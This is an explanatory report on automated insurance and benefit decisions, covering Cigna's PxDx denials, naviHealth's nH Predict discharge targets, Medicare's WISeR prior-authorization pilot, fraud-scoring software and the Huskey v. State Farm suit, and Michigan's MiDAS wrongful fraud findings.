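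Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, had a $350 blood test in the fall of 2021 because his own doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed it. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, in a letter that called the test "not medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Doctors find a deficiency by testing for it, so that requirement would rule out almost any first test. An independent reviewer found the test justified seven months after van Terheyden had it, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to the patient's records, which suggests that reading them doesn't help much if the reviewer then applies a rule as rigid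 as the software's.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to pay for certain routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and declined to explain further. Cigna added that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. That is true, but the patient may still get the bill. The explanation about faster payment fits badly with the nerve test, which Cigna had been paying for without any review. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, made the same objection to the whole system, saying that Cigna had been paying all these claims before and then stopped.

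The list may have been reasonable. Muney said it identified care that Cigna considered unneeded or harmful, and the company may have been entitled to refuse many of the claims. Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, also stop payment automatically when a claim has the wrong codes, but they don't use that system to refuse claims on medical grounds. Cigna's software had found only that two codes didn't match, but the letter to van Terheyden gave a medical reason and carried a doctor's signature.

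### naviHealth and the 1% target

naviHealth used more elaborate software and put more people between the software and the denial. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated it for the health news site STAT, using internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. In the process they describe, a case manager, typically a therapist or nurse, entered a patient's diagnoses and then answered questions from drop-down menus. Could the patient eat with a spoon, or read and understand a newspaper? How much help did the patient need to reach the toilet? nH Predict compared the answers with a database of six million patients and returned an estimated length of stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it was 17 days.

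The forecast also gave a target discharge date. According to a training document, case managers were supposed to discuss the date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not leave the patient "surprised". They were supposed to discuss the forecast again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Near the date, the case manager assembled the medical records and either argued for a longer stay or recommended that naviHealth stop paying. A physician employed by naviHealth made the final decision.

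In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the length nH Predict forecast, and in 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the forecasts for ten patients added up to 100 days, the 2023 target was to keep their combined stays to less than 101 days.

That left little room for a patient who recovered slowly. One case manager had 27 patients when Ross and Herman visited. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% allowance would be less than five days across all of them. LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, described a patient whose forecast was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond that. Those 16 days would be more than three times the allowance, so a case manager with such a patient could meet the target only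 if other patients left before their forecast dates.

The target was looser than it sounds because some patients left early. The 2023 figure included "short stays", when patients chose to recover at home or soon returned to the hospital. In a case manager's figures, a patient who left on day five of a 17-day forecast would free 12 days for someone else, whether that patient went home or got worse and returned to the hospital. Case managers in one internal presentation met the target early in 2023 but exceeded it by the summer, so it didn't determine the outcome of every case.

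Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. The company also faulted her for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. When a 78-year-old man still couldn't manage the stairs at his home after knee surgery, she said, a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to "butt bump" up and down them. Lynch herself said Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay for him, so the case is better evidence of the pressure on her than of a wrongful denial.

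naviHealth said the 1% target was one of several measures of performance and came from company-wide data. If case managers missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, but would not apply it to an individual patient. It also denied giving employees an incentive to use a tool to refuse care. The documents confirm that the target existed. The claim that it could cost people their jobs rests on what three former employees said, and none of the documents shows how often a case manager held back a request for more days because of it.

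### What naviHealth's doctors read

Ross and Herman do not report that naviHealth's physicians had a length-of-stay target of their own. In principle, then, they could correct a case manager who recommended ending a patient's care too early or refuse one who asked for more time. Most of the complaints were about refusals. In 2021, staff working in at least two states protested that physicians had overruled their recommendations to keep paying for very sick patients' care. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. An attorney at the Medicare Rights Center, which helps patients with coverage, cautioned that whether the denials broke Medicare's rules depended on the details of each case.

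When staff complained, a supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and that poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases. A senior clinical manager at naviHealth said the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case. The supervisor's remark was about one reviewer, so it doesn't show what the others did.

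There is better evidence that a doctor took the forecast into account in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. In 2019, nH Predict forecast that she would need a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. Her medical notes from the same month described severe pain, and she couldn't dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative". The 1% target can't explain the doctor's use of the number, because naviHealth was working for a different insurer and UnitedHealth didn't buy it until 2020.

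Some families also learned the discharge date early. Gloria Bent said naviHealth called with a date for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, before the nursing facility's clinical staff had evaluated him. naviHealth later backed off that date and said its policy is to run the algorithm only after the evaluation.

If a nurse at a facility argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, a 2020 training document suggested replying that the forecast came from a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients, and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Asking this does invite evidence, but it also makes the average patient's discharge date the default until somebody proves otherwise.

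Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, said that naviHealth's physicians usually had little information about his patients when he called about a request. But he often persuaded them to approve inpatient rehabilitation. Since facts from another doctor could evidently change their minds, it is more troubling if they hadn't read those facts in the file.

naviHealth's position has been consistent. Its spokesperson told KFF Health News that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". After patients sued in 2023, UnitedHealth repeated to Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Literally, this can be true of every denial, since a physician signed each one. It describes the process less well if case managers stopped asking for more time, because a physician would then receive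 a file in which nobody at naviHealth was arguing for the patient.

Several former employees thought the forecast itself was useful, and one supported it because most patients want to go home, where they have a lower risk of infection. Nursing homes had also earned large profits by keeping patients as long as they could. A 2022 paper co-written by the UnitedHealth executive who oversaw naviHealth reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. Some of that money would have paid for days that patients didn't need, but outsiders can't tell how much because naviHealth has published no study of how nH Predict performs in practice.

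### UnitedHealthcare's refusals of admission

The 1% target applied to patients who were already in a facility. UnitedHealthcare also refused many more of them at the door, according to figures that the company gave to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations:

| Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
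| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute facilities as a whole was 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019, but still below 22.7%. It must therefore have denied requests for the other post-acute facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, at a combined rate above 22.7%. Post-acute requests are a small part of all requests, so the large increase in denials hardly changed the overall rate.

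naviHealth's first full year of managing this care for UnitedHealthcare was 2022. The timing suggests that naviHealth mattered, although the post-acute rate had already risen slightly in 2020. The subcommittee's staff found no sign that members had become less likely to need this care. Medicare had also relaxed some admission requirements during the pandemic, so stricter federal rules can't explain the rise.

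Some patients may have gone home with visiting nurses instead. UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home health care in naviHealth's first full year as in the year before. The company said it had started requiring authorization for some home visits that hadn't needed it, and that patients had come to prefer home care. The data don't show how many patients who received home visits had first asked for a nursing facility.

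Sources disagree about whether nH Predict influenced these refusals. According to notes for a January 2022 presentation, a care coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee in 2024 that the notes were mistaken if they suggested the algorithm decided admissions. But a current and a former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had also used the forecast to screen requests for skilled nursing care until the summer of 2023. naviHealth did not address that claim directly and repeated that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

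A set of routing rules is less disputed. Until November 2023, naviHealth's nurses and therapists could not approve nursing facility care for most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home, or for certain patients with dementia or open wounds. They had to send these requests to a physician. If a nursing home resident broke a hip, for example, the request for daily therapy went to a physician. Employees believed that a nurse or therapist could probably have approved the same request for someone who lived in an apartment.

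naviHealth said that such cases were complex and needed a physician's expertise. Employees said the physicians almost always refused them. The company rejected that description but also said that it didn't know its denial rates, so it could hardly show that the employees were wrong. In November 2023 it withdrew the restrictions, after what it called a standard review had found that frontline staff could approve more of these cases themselves.

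Under Medicare's rules, a case must go to a doctor or similar professional before the insurer can deny it. Sending a difficult case to a doctor can therefore be either a safeguard or a step toward denial. Only the physicians' decisions would show which purpose these referrals usually served, and naviHealth has not published them.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model introduced it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The model is due to run until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired one technology company for each state. A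 clinic can treat the patient without requesting authorization, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

According to Bair's *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2026), CMS chose these services because they are typically elective, have published coverage criteria and have a history of suspected fraud or waste. The pilot excludes emergencies and services that would be dangerous to delay. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said in December 2025 that the pilot's purpose was "not to deny care" but to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office in charge of the pilot, said it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

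CMS states that appropriately licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. Little is known about what the software shows these clinicians. Bair notes that such systems can extract facts from records, select requests for extra scrutiny or flag missing items, and that any of these can shape the clinician's decision. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says its technology automates approvals and is "never used to deny care", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

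The few accounts of the reviews themselves come from clinics. In KFF Health News's *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a supervisor at an Oklahoma radiology practice said that reviewers had asked for images already in the file. The reviewers may have relied on an incomplete software summary or been careless.

The clinicians are employed or contracted by companies with a financial stake in the outcome. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain payments to the companies. CMS pays the companies a percentage of the spending they avert. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the regional contractors that usually process Medicare's claims are instead paid for the cost of their reviews.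 The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq (2026), cites an allegation that the companies' share can reach 20%. At that rate, a company would earn $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it.

CMS built two checks into the payments. A company loses its share for a wrongful denial if the patient wins on appeal, but keeps the full share if the patient doesn't appeal. CMS also scores each company on measures that include timeliness, clear explanations and appeals, and pays less for low scores. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. EFF (2026) found from those records that a low score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%.

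That penalty can still matter because it applies to a company's whole payment. Suppose a company would earn $10 million from sound denials alone. If wrongful denials lowered its score enough to trigger a 10% cut, it would need to earn more than $1.1 million from them to offset the cut. The penalty therefore discourages a company from making a few wrongful denials, but not from making a great many. CMS also has other sanctions, such as withholding payment from a company that misses its deadlines.

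### WISeR's first year

CMS says the companies should answer requests within 72 hours. By February 6, New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter, the Arizona contractor, after learning that it had sent no decision letters. One request in the records EFF obtained went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

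Some of the delay had little to do with AI. Ohio's online portal didn't work fully for weeks, and in Arizona a billing mismatch led to refused payments for procedures Zyter had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Zyter told CMS that its problems were "technical in nature and did not affect the clinical review process". Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. If these accounts are right, the early delays reflect a rushed launch more than poor judgment by reviewers.

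The approval rates are more direct evidence of what the reviewers did. Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, approved 47% of requests. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% were approved on the first try. Virtix and one other company together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. On March 17, CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following the pilot's guidance. This criticism carries weight because CMS designed the program and hired Virtix.

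The states aren't easy to compare. About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A high approval rate in Ohio during that period would not show how carefully anyone reviewed the requests. In other states, some refusals may result from missing paperwork rather than from a clinician misjudging a patient's need. Bair proposes that every refusal identify the coverage rule, the missing evidence and the type of reason, so that outsiders could count the two kinds separately.

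CMS has continued to press Virtix. It required a corrective action plan because the company had missed the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The plan addressed how quickly Virtix answered, and CMS has not published an independent check of whether the denials were correct.

Later data show that the pilot has reduced treatment. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Use of the targeted services fell by about 20%, and steroid injections for back pain fell by about 15% from January to June, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Services that didn't need authorization showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

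The drop can include treatments that reviewers refused, that are still waiting for an answer, or that doctors stopped offering because of the paperwork. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had regular injections for back pain, told CBS News that he spent ten hours driving over two trips to get one injection under the new rules. He then skipped a third appointment that would only have involved a form. CMS intended the pilot to cut wasteful care, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost care was wasteful.

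The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal of the pilot, and a House committee's attempt to defund it stalled. CMS may add more services. In a June 2025 planning document, it listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possibilities. Adding them would weaken its argument that the pilot covers care that can safely wait.

### Time, targets and pay

A clinician formally made the denial in each of these systems, but the pressures on the decision differed. Cigna's doctors lacked time, and they couldn't have read the files at the speed they worked. An insurer could relieve that pressure by hiring more doctors, though van Terheyden's first appeal suggests that a doctor with more time can still reach the same wrong answer.

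More time would have helped at naviHealth too, where one case manager's list at one point reached 40 patients, but it would not have removed the target. Even with a whole day for each patient, a case manager would still have had to keep the total stay within 1% of the forecast and account for the extra days whenever patients recovered more slowly than nH Predict expected. The target also applied to the people who knew the patients best, since case managers spoke regularly with patients and their families, while the physicians who made the final decisions relied largely on the file.

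In WISeR, the company has the financial interest. No public evidence shows that individual clinicians receive a share of the savings or have to meet a denial quota. Even if a reviewer had plenty of time, no personal target and complete freedom to disagree with the software, the company would still decide how many reviewers to hire, what the software shows them and which requests get a second look, and it earns nothing from an approval. Cigna and UnitedHealth also save money when they deny claims, but their members and employers can switch to another insurer. A patient in traditional Medicare can't choose a different WISeR contractor except by seeking treatment in another state, as Curry said he might do in Kansas.

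The evidence is also uneven. Cigna's records include the time per decision, and the man who designed the system confirmed that nobody reviewed the cases. For naviHealth, documents establish the target, but only employees' accounts connect it to particular denials. The WISeR records show the most about how a reviewing company earns its money and the least about how its reviewers work. However, CMS, a public agency, is still handing these records over to EFF, and later releases could include missing details such as how long clinicians spend on a request and how often they disagree with the software.

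## How are claims flagged as fraud, and who is flagged wrongly?

The reviewers at Cigna, naviHealth and the WISeR contractors had to decide whether a patient needed care. In home and car insurance, software often looks for signs that the claimant may be lying, which can also hold up a claim. An honest person whose claim is flagged may still be paid, but later and after answering more questions.

### How a fraud score is built

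Insurers say little about their fraud software, arguing that publicity would help fraudsters. Huskey's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which opened a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, gives one of the more detailed public descriptions. It draws on marketing material from FRISS, which sells fraud scores to insurers, and describes a score with four components.

Some of the score comes from rules the insurer writes, such as flagging any theft reported within a month of buying the policy. A statistical model adds up the results of thousands of decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the claim. A text-mining tool searches for suspicious words and phrases. Another tool searches for links between claims, people and businesses. If five supposed strangers report accidents and give the same phone number, this search can connect them even though each accident looks ordinary.

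Fraud systems can also use anomaly detection, which compares each claim with similar ones and flags outliers, such as a roof repair billed at twice the usual local price. This method doesn't need past examples of fraud, so it can find new schemes. But it can also flag an honest claim for an unusually expensive repair, as the repair of an old slate roof may be. In August 2025 CMS launched a competition for machine-learning models that find anomalies in Medicare claims, according to Law360's *How Courts May Interpret Data-Driven Healthcare Fraud Suits* (2025). CMS asked for explainable models, which would let an investigator see why a claim stood out.

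FRISS also promotes its use of outside data, including crime statistics, social media and how urban a neighborhood is. Much of this describes where the claimant lives and has no direct bearing on whether a pipe burst.

According to an industry presentation that the complaint cites, claims that score 50 or less go to quick review or fast payment. If the score is slightly higher, an adjuster spends extra time on the claim and may need a supervisor's decision before paying. Claims with high scores go to specialists. FRISS recalculates the score when the claimant adds details and again before payment, so a claim first marked for quick handling can lose that status weeks later.

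### What a flag sets off

A flag is only a reason to investigate further. The adjuster may ask for receipts, order another inspection or interview the claimant, and if doubts remain, the special investigations unit may take over. Some requests are intrusive. Carrier Management (2019) reported that a State Farm attorney demanded bank statements and income tax returns from a policyholder named Nash while the company was processing a damage claim. An insurer can have a sound reason to ask for such records, because money trouble is a motive for faking a loss, but an honest policyholder has to hand over private information and wait for the insurer to review it.

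A leaking roof also goes on leaking during an investigation, and an insurer that counts only its denials would miss this harm entirely.

### Why most flagged claimants can be honest

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims and 2% of them are fraudulent. Its software catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. About three in four of the 6,500 flagged claims are honest.

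An error rate of 5% sounds low, but here it applies to a group 49 times as large as the group of fraudsters. If *p* is the fraudulent share of all claims, the honest share of flagged claims is

0.05(1 − p) / [0.05(1 − p) + 0.80p]

The result depends heavily on *p*, even when the software stays the same:

| Fraudulent share of 100,000 claims | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of flagged claims |
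| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 93% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 86% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 75% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 54% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

When fewer than about 6% of claims are fraudulent, most of the people flagged are honest. A vendor's test results can therefore mislead insurers. If the vendor tested the same software on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, only about 6% of the people flagged would be honest. That share would be much higher among an insurer's ordinary claims, where fraud is less common.

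Investigators can clear many of the honest claimants who were flagged. If they are right about 90% of the honest claimants and 90% of the fraudsters, they will accuse 1,440 guilty people and 490 innocent ones, so about a quarter of the accused will still be innocent. If the insurer treats each flag as proof without investigating, it will accuse all 4,900 honest claimants who were flagged.

### Insurers' case for screening

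The same numbers give insurers a good argument for using the software. If investigators picked 6,500 claims at random, they would find about 130 frauds, compared with 1,600 among the 6,500 claims the software flags. The insurer could pay the other 93,500 claims quickly, and only 400 of those would be fraudulent. Without any screening, it would have to question far more honest people to catch the same amount of fraud, or pay the fraudsters and raise everyone's premiums to cover the cost.

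The insurance industry's most cited estimate of fraud losses in the United States is $308.6 billion a year. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an alliance that includes insurers, made the estimate in 2022. The total covers many kinds of insurance as well as Medicare and Medicaid, and the coalition put property and casualty fraud, which includes home insurance, at $45 billion. Both figures are rough because they depend on assumptions about undetected fraud, and the insurers in the coalition benefit from public concern about fraud. The total also doesn't measure the share of losses that screening software could prevent, which an insurer would need to know to justify a particular system.

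Screening that saves the insurer money may still be unfair. If each fraudulent claim in the 2% example is for $10,000 and investigators stop all 1,600 that the software flags, the insurer saves $16 million. If delay and paperwork cost each of the 4,900 honest claimants it flags $1,000, they lose $4.9 million in total. The savings are larger than the losses, and some may reach policyholders through lower premiums, but the losses fall on a small group of honest people. This is more unfair if the same people are wrongly flagged every time.

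### Learning from past investigations

A fraud-detection model learns from examples of fraud, which come from claims that somebody chose to investigate. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 10,000 claims and a true fraud rate of 2%. Investigators check 1,000 randomly chosen claims in the first and 250 in the second, without making mistakes. They will find about 20 frauds in the first neighborhood and five in the second. If the insurer's data treat every uninvestigated claim as honest, a model will rate claims from the first neighborhood as four times as likely to be fraudulent. The insurer will then send more investigators there, and they will find more fraud.

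The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, made this point in a 2021 letter to state insurance regulators, which the complaint against State Farm quotes: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." The loop resembles the one in health insurance, where a model learns from an insurer's past denials, but even perfectly accurate fraud investigators can't prevent this one. An insurer could weaken it by investigating a random sample of all claims and training the model only on those, but it would then have to question some people it didn't suspect.

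Removing race from the data doesn't prevent bias, since a model can use ZIP codes and other facts that correlate with race. State Farm evidently knows that models can be biased. The complaint cites a patent the company received in 2022 that describes how to identify "undesired factors" and stop a model from using them to set premiums. The plaintiffs found no public sign that State Farm had done the same for claims.

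Adjusters can suspect whole neighborhoods without any software. In 2017 a pipe burst in a six-apartment building owned by Darryl Williams, a Black landlord on Chicago's South Side. State Farm's adjuster doubted his account and told him, "We have a lot of fraud in your area", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune. When he couldn't give her a second phone number for a tenant, she asked whether "you people" didn't use Facebook, according to a court opinion reported by Carrier Management. State Farm eventually paid a small fraction of the claim.

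Williams's company, Connectors Realty, sued State Farm in 2019, alleging that it presumed claims from Black-majority ZIP codes in Illinois to be fraudulent. In August 2024 a federal judge refused State Farm's request for a ruling in its favor, which moved the case toward trial (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured’s Discrimination Claims*, 2024). The two sides jointly dismissed the case in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Discrimination Suit Against State Farm Dropped by Policyholder*, 2025), so no jury decided whether State Farm had discriminated. An investigation that begins with a remark like the adjuster's can also end up in the records used to train a model.

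### The survey behind Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Matteson, Illinois, reported hail damage to her roof in June 2021. By her account, State Farm didn't respond for more than a month. Its adjuster then declined to inspect the outside of the roof, and after nearly four months the company agreed to pay only for interior repairs. Meanwhile, water leaked into her kitchen and two bathrooms. She sued in December 2022 on behalf of Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states.

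The lawsuit relies on a survey because one homeowner's experience can't establish a racial pattern. In 2021 the polling company YouGov questioned 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in those states. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law at New York University, which also represents Huskey, was responsible for the survey and its analysis, according to NPR Illinois (2022).

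| Experience with a State Farm claim | White homeowners | Black homeowners | Probability of such a gap by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| Asked for additional material | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The gap in paperwork is the most convincing. If State Farm had asked Black respondents for more material as often as white respondents, about 69 of the 151 would have had to supply it, but about 97 did. The complaint calls the gap in interactions statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because researchers usually require a p-value under 5%. The answer categories also overlap, since "one to three" and "three or more" both include three.

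State Farm objected that the survey might not have accounted for influences other than race. The objection has some merit, because large claims and claims for old roofs may need more documents than small claims for new roofs. If Black and white respondents had different kinds of losses, some of the gap would not be due to suspicion. The public description of the survey doesn't mention whether the analysts adjusted for such differences.

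In March 2022 a storm blew the roof membrane off four neighboring townhomes in Evanston, including that of Riian Wynn, who joined the suit in 2023. Wynn, who is Black, and a white neighbor with similar damage filed claims with State Farm on the same day. Wynn says that her claim took about three months longer and required dozens more interactions, and that State Farm paid for less of the work. The shared storm, filing date and insurer rule out several innocent explanations, but the comparison covers only two homes and relies on the plaintiff's own account.

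### What connects State Farm's software to the gap

The survey measured what happened to claimants, but it can't show whether software caused it, because prejudiced adjusters could produce the same figures. The plaintiffs therefore try to connect State Farm to fraud-scoring tools through public information about its suppliers.

State Farm has disclosed that it licenses a system called Technology Analytics for Claims, which searches the text of its claim files for possible fraud. In fiscal 2019 it was also the largest customer of Duck Creek, which sells claims software and has been a partner of FRISS since at least 2018. Based on these facts, the complaint alleges "on information and belief" that State Farm uses the FRISS score or similar tools. Lawyers use that phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Being a customer of a company that works with FRISS doesn't establish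 that State Farm had FRISS score Huskey's roof claim.

State Farm denies discriminating. It told NPR Illinois that it took the filing seriously and that the suit "does not reflect the values we hold". In its request to dismiss the case, State Farm (2023) complained that the plaintiffs pointed to an "unspecified combination" of tools that "somehow" affected Black customers differently. The evidence does have this gap, but the plaintiffs could hardly specify tools that State Farm keeps confidential.

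### What the judge decided in 2023

The plaintiffs claim "disparate impact", meaning that a policy harms one racial group more than another, whatever its purpose. They don't accuse State Farm of intending to discriminate. Federal housing law allows such claims, but the plaintiffs must show a statistical gap, identify a specific policy, and connect that policy to the gap.

In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let the main claim proceed. In her *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), she found it plausible that fraud algorithms had caused longer waits and more scrutiny for Black customers. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so she did not find that State Farm's software is biased, or even that it scores claims for fraud.

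The legal question was whether the Fair Housing Act (FHA) covers how an insurer handles claims. One part of the act forbids racial discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. Lenders require home insurance, and Kendall reasoned that the insurance remains such a service after the buyer moves in. She acknowledged that the appeals court above her had never applied this part of the act to claims handling and that the plaintiffs were "testing the FHA's boundaries".

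The judge dismissed two other housing claims. One required proof that State Farm had made the homes unavailable, and damage or loss of value wasn't enough. The other concerned financial assistance for housing, which the appeals court had already held does not include insurance. Huskey also couldn't ask for an order changing State Farm's future conduct, because she was no longer a customer.

State Farm raised a broader defense under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law that leaves much of insurance regulation to the states. Kendall rejected this defense for the time being because Illinois law also bans racial discrimination by insurers, so the federal claim didn't conflict with it. In March 2024, another judge of the same court cited her ruling in *PCI v. HUD* (2024) when listing claims processing among the parts of the business that involve no actuarial decisions. The distinction matters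 because insurers can defend a difference in premiums as a difference in risk, but that defense is harder to apply when two customers have already suffered the same loss.

### The search for the software

The plaintiffs then had to find out which tools State Farm uses. In February 2024 Sunil Harjani, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any of the alleged tools existed and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. He ordered both sides to first identify the tools that sort suspicious or complex claims from simple ones. The data on all customers' claims, which could confirm or refute the survey, would come in a later phase.

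The case has moved slowly. The plaintiffs sent subpoenas to Duck Creek, Salesforce and five other companies, but a judge temporarily halted them in April 2024 after State Farm sought a protective order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) records that State Farm won that order in January 2025 and that the judge mostly denied the plaintiffs' request to force it to disclose more. He left room for State Farm to supplement its answers and for the plaintiffs to question a company representative.

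Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, was still under way in February 2026. Bailey later wrote in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that a judge had refused in March to dismiss the case. Bailey probably misdated the 2023 ruling, since State Farm answered the complaint in October 2023 and the Clearinghouse records no second request to dismiss. More than three years after Huskey sued, no court had decided whether the software treats Black customers differently.

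### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The best evidence of how often automated fraud accusations were wrong comes from Michigan's MiDAS, which was part of the state's unemployment insurance program and involved no private insurer. The state later reviewed its own cases and published the results, which insurers rarely do.

Michigan adopted the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) under financial pressure. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency could use the system to accuse a person of fraud, decide the case and start collecting money without anyone on its staff reading the file.

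The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared records and raised a flag when they didn't match. It then sent the person a questionnaire, decided the case using fixed if-then rules, issued a notice of fraud and began collection. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain answers led to a fraud finding. The questionnaire was multiple-choice and didn't say what had caused the flag, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), so an honest person might not have known what to explain.

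Many of the flags came from crude averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks, including the weeks spent collecting unemployment benefits.

A fraud finding stopped the benefits at once and carried a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment. A worker accused of wrongly taking $1,000 could owe $5,000. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds, often without confirming that the person had received the notice. Among those who said they were wrongly accused, one declared bankruptcy and another, Jason Doss of suburban Detroit, told Bridge Magazine that the deductions from his pay were "like being robbed".

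### Michigan's count of its own errors

Most accounts repeat an error rate of 93%, which comes from a partial review in 2016. Of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, the state re-examined 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

In August 2017, the state finished a larger review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, involving 49,910 people. The computer alone made 40,195 of these findings, and the state reversed 85% of those, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Including findings with some staff involvement, the state reversed 43,928, or 70%. These lower figures are better evidence than the 93% because they cover the whole period, but they still mean the computer was wrong far more often than right.

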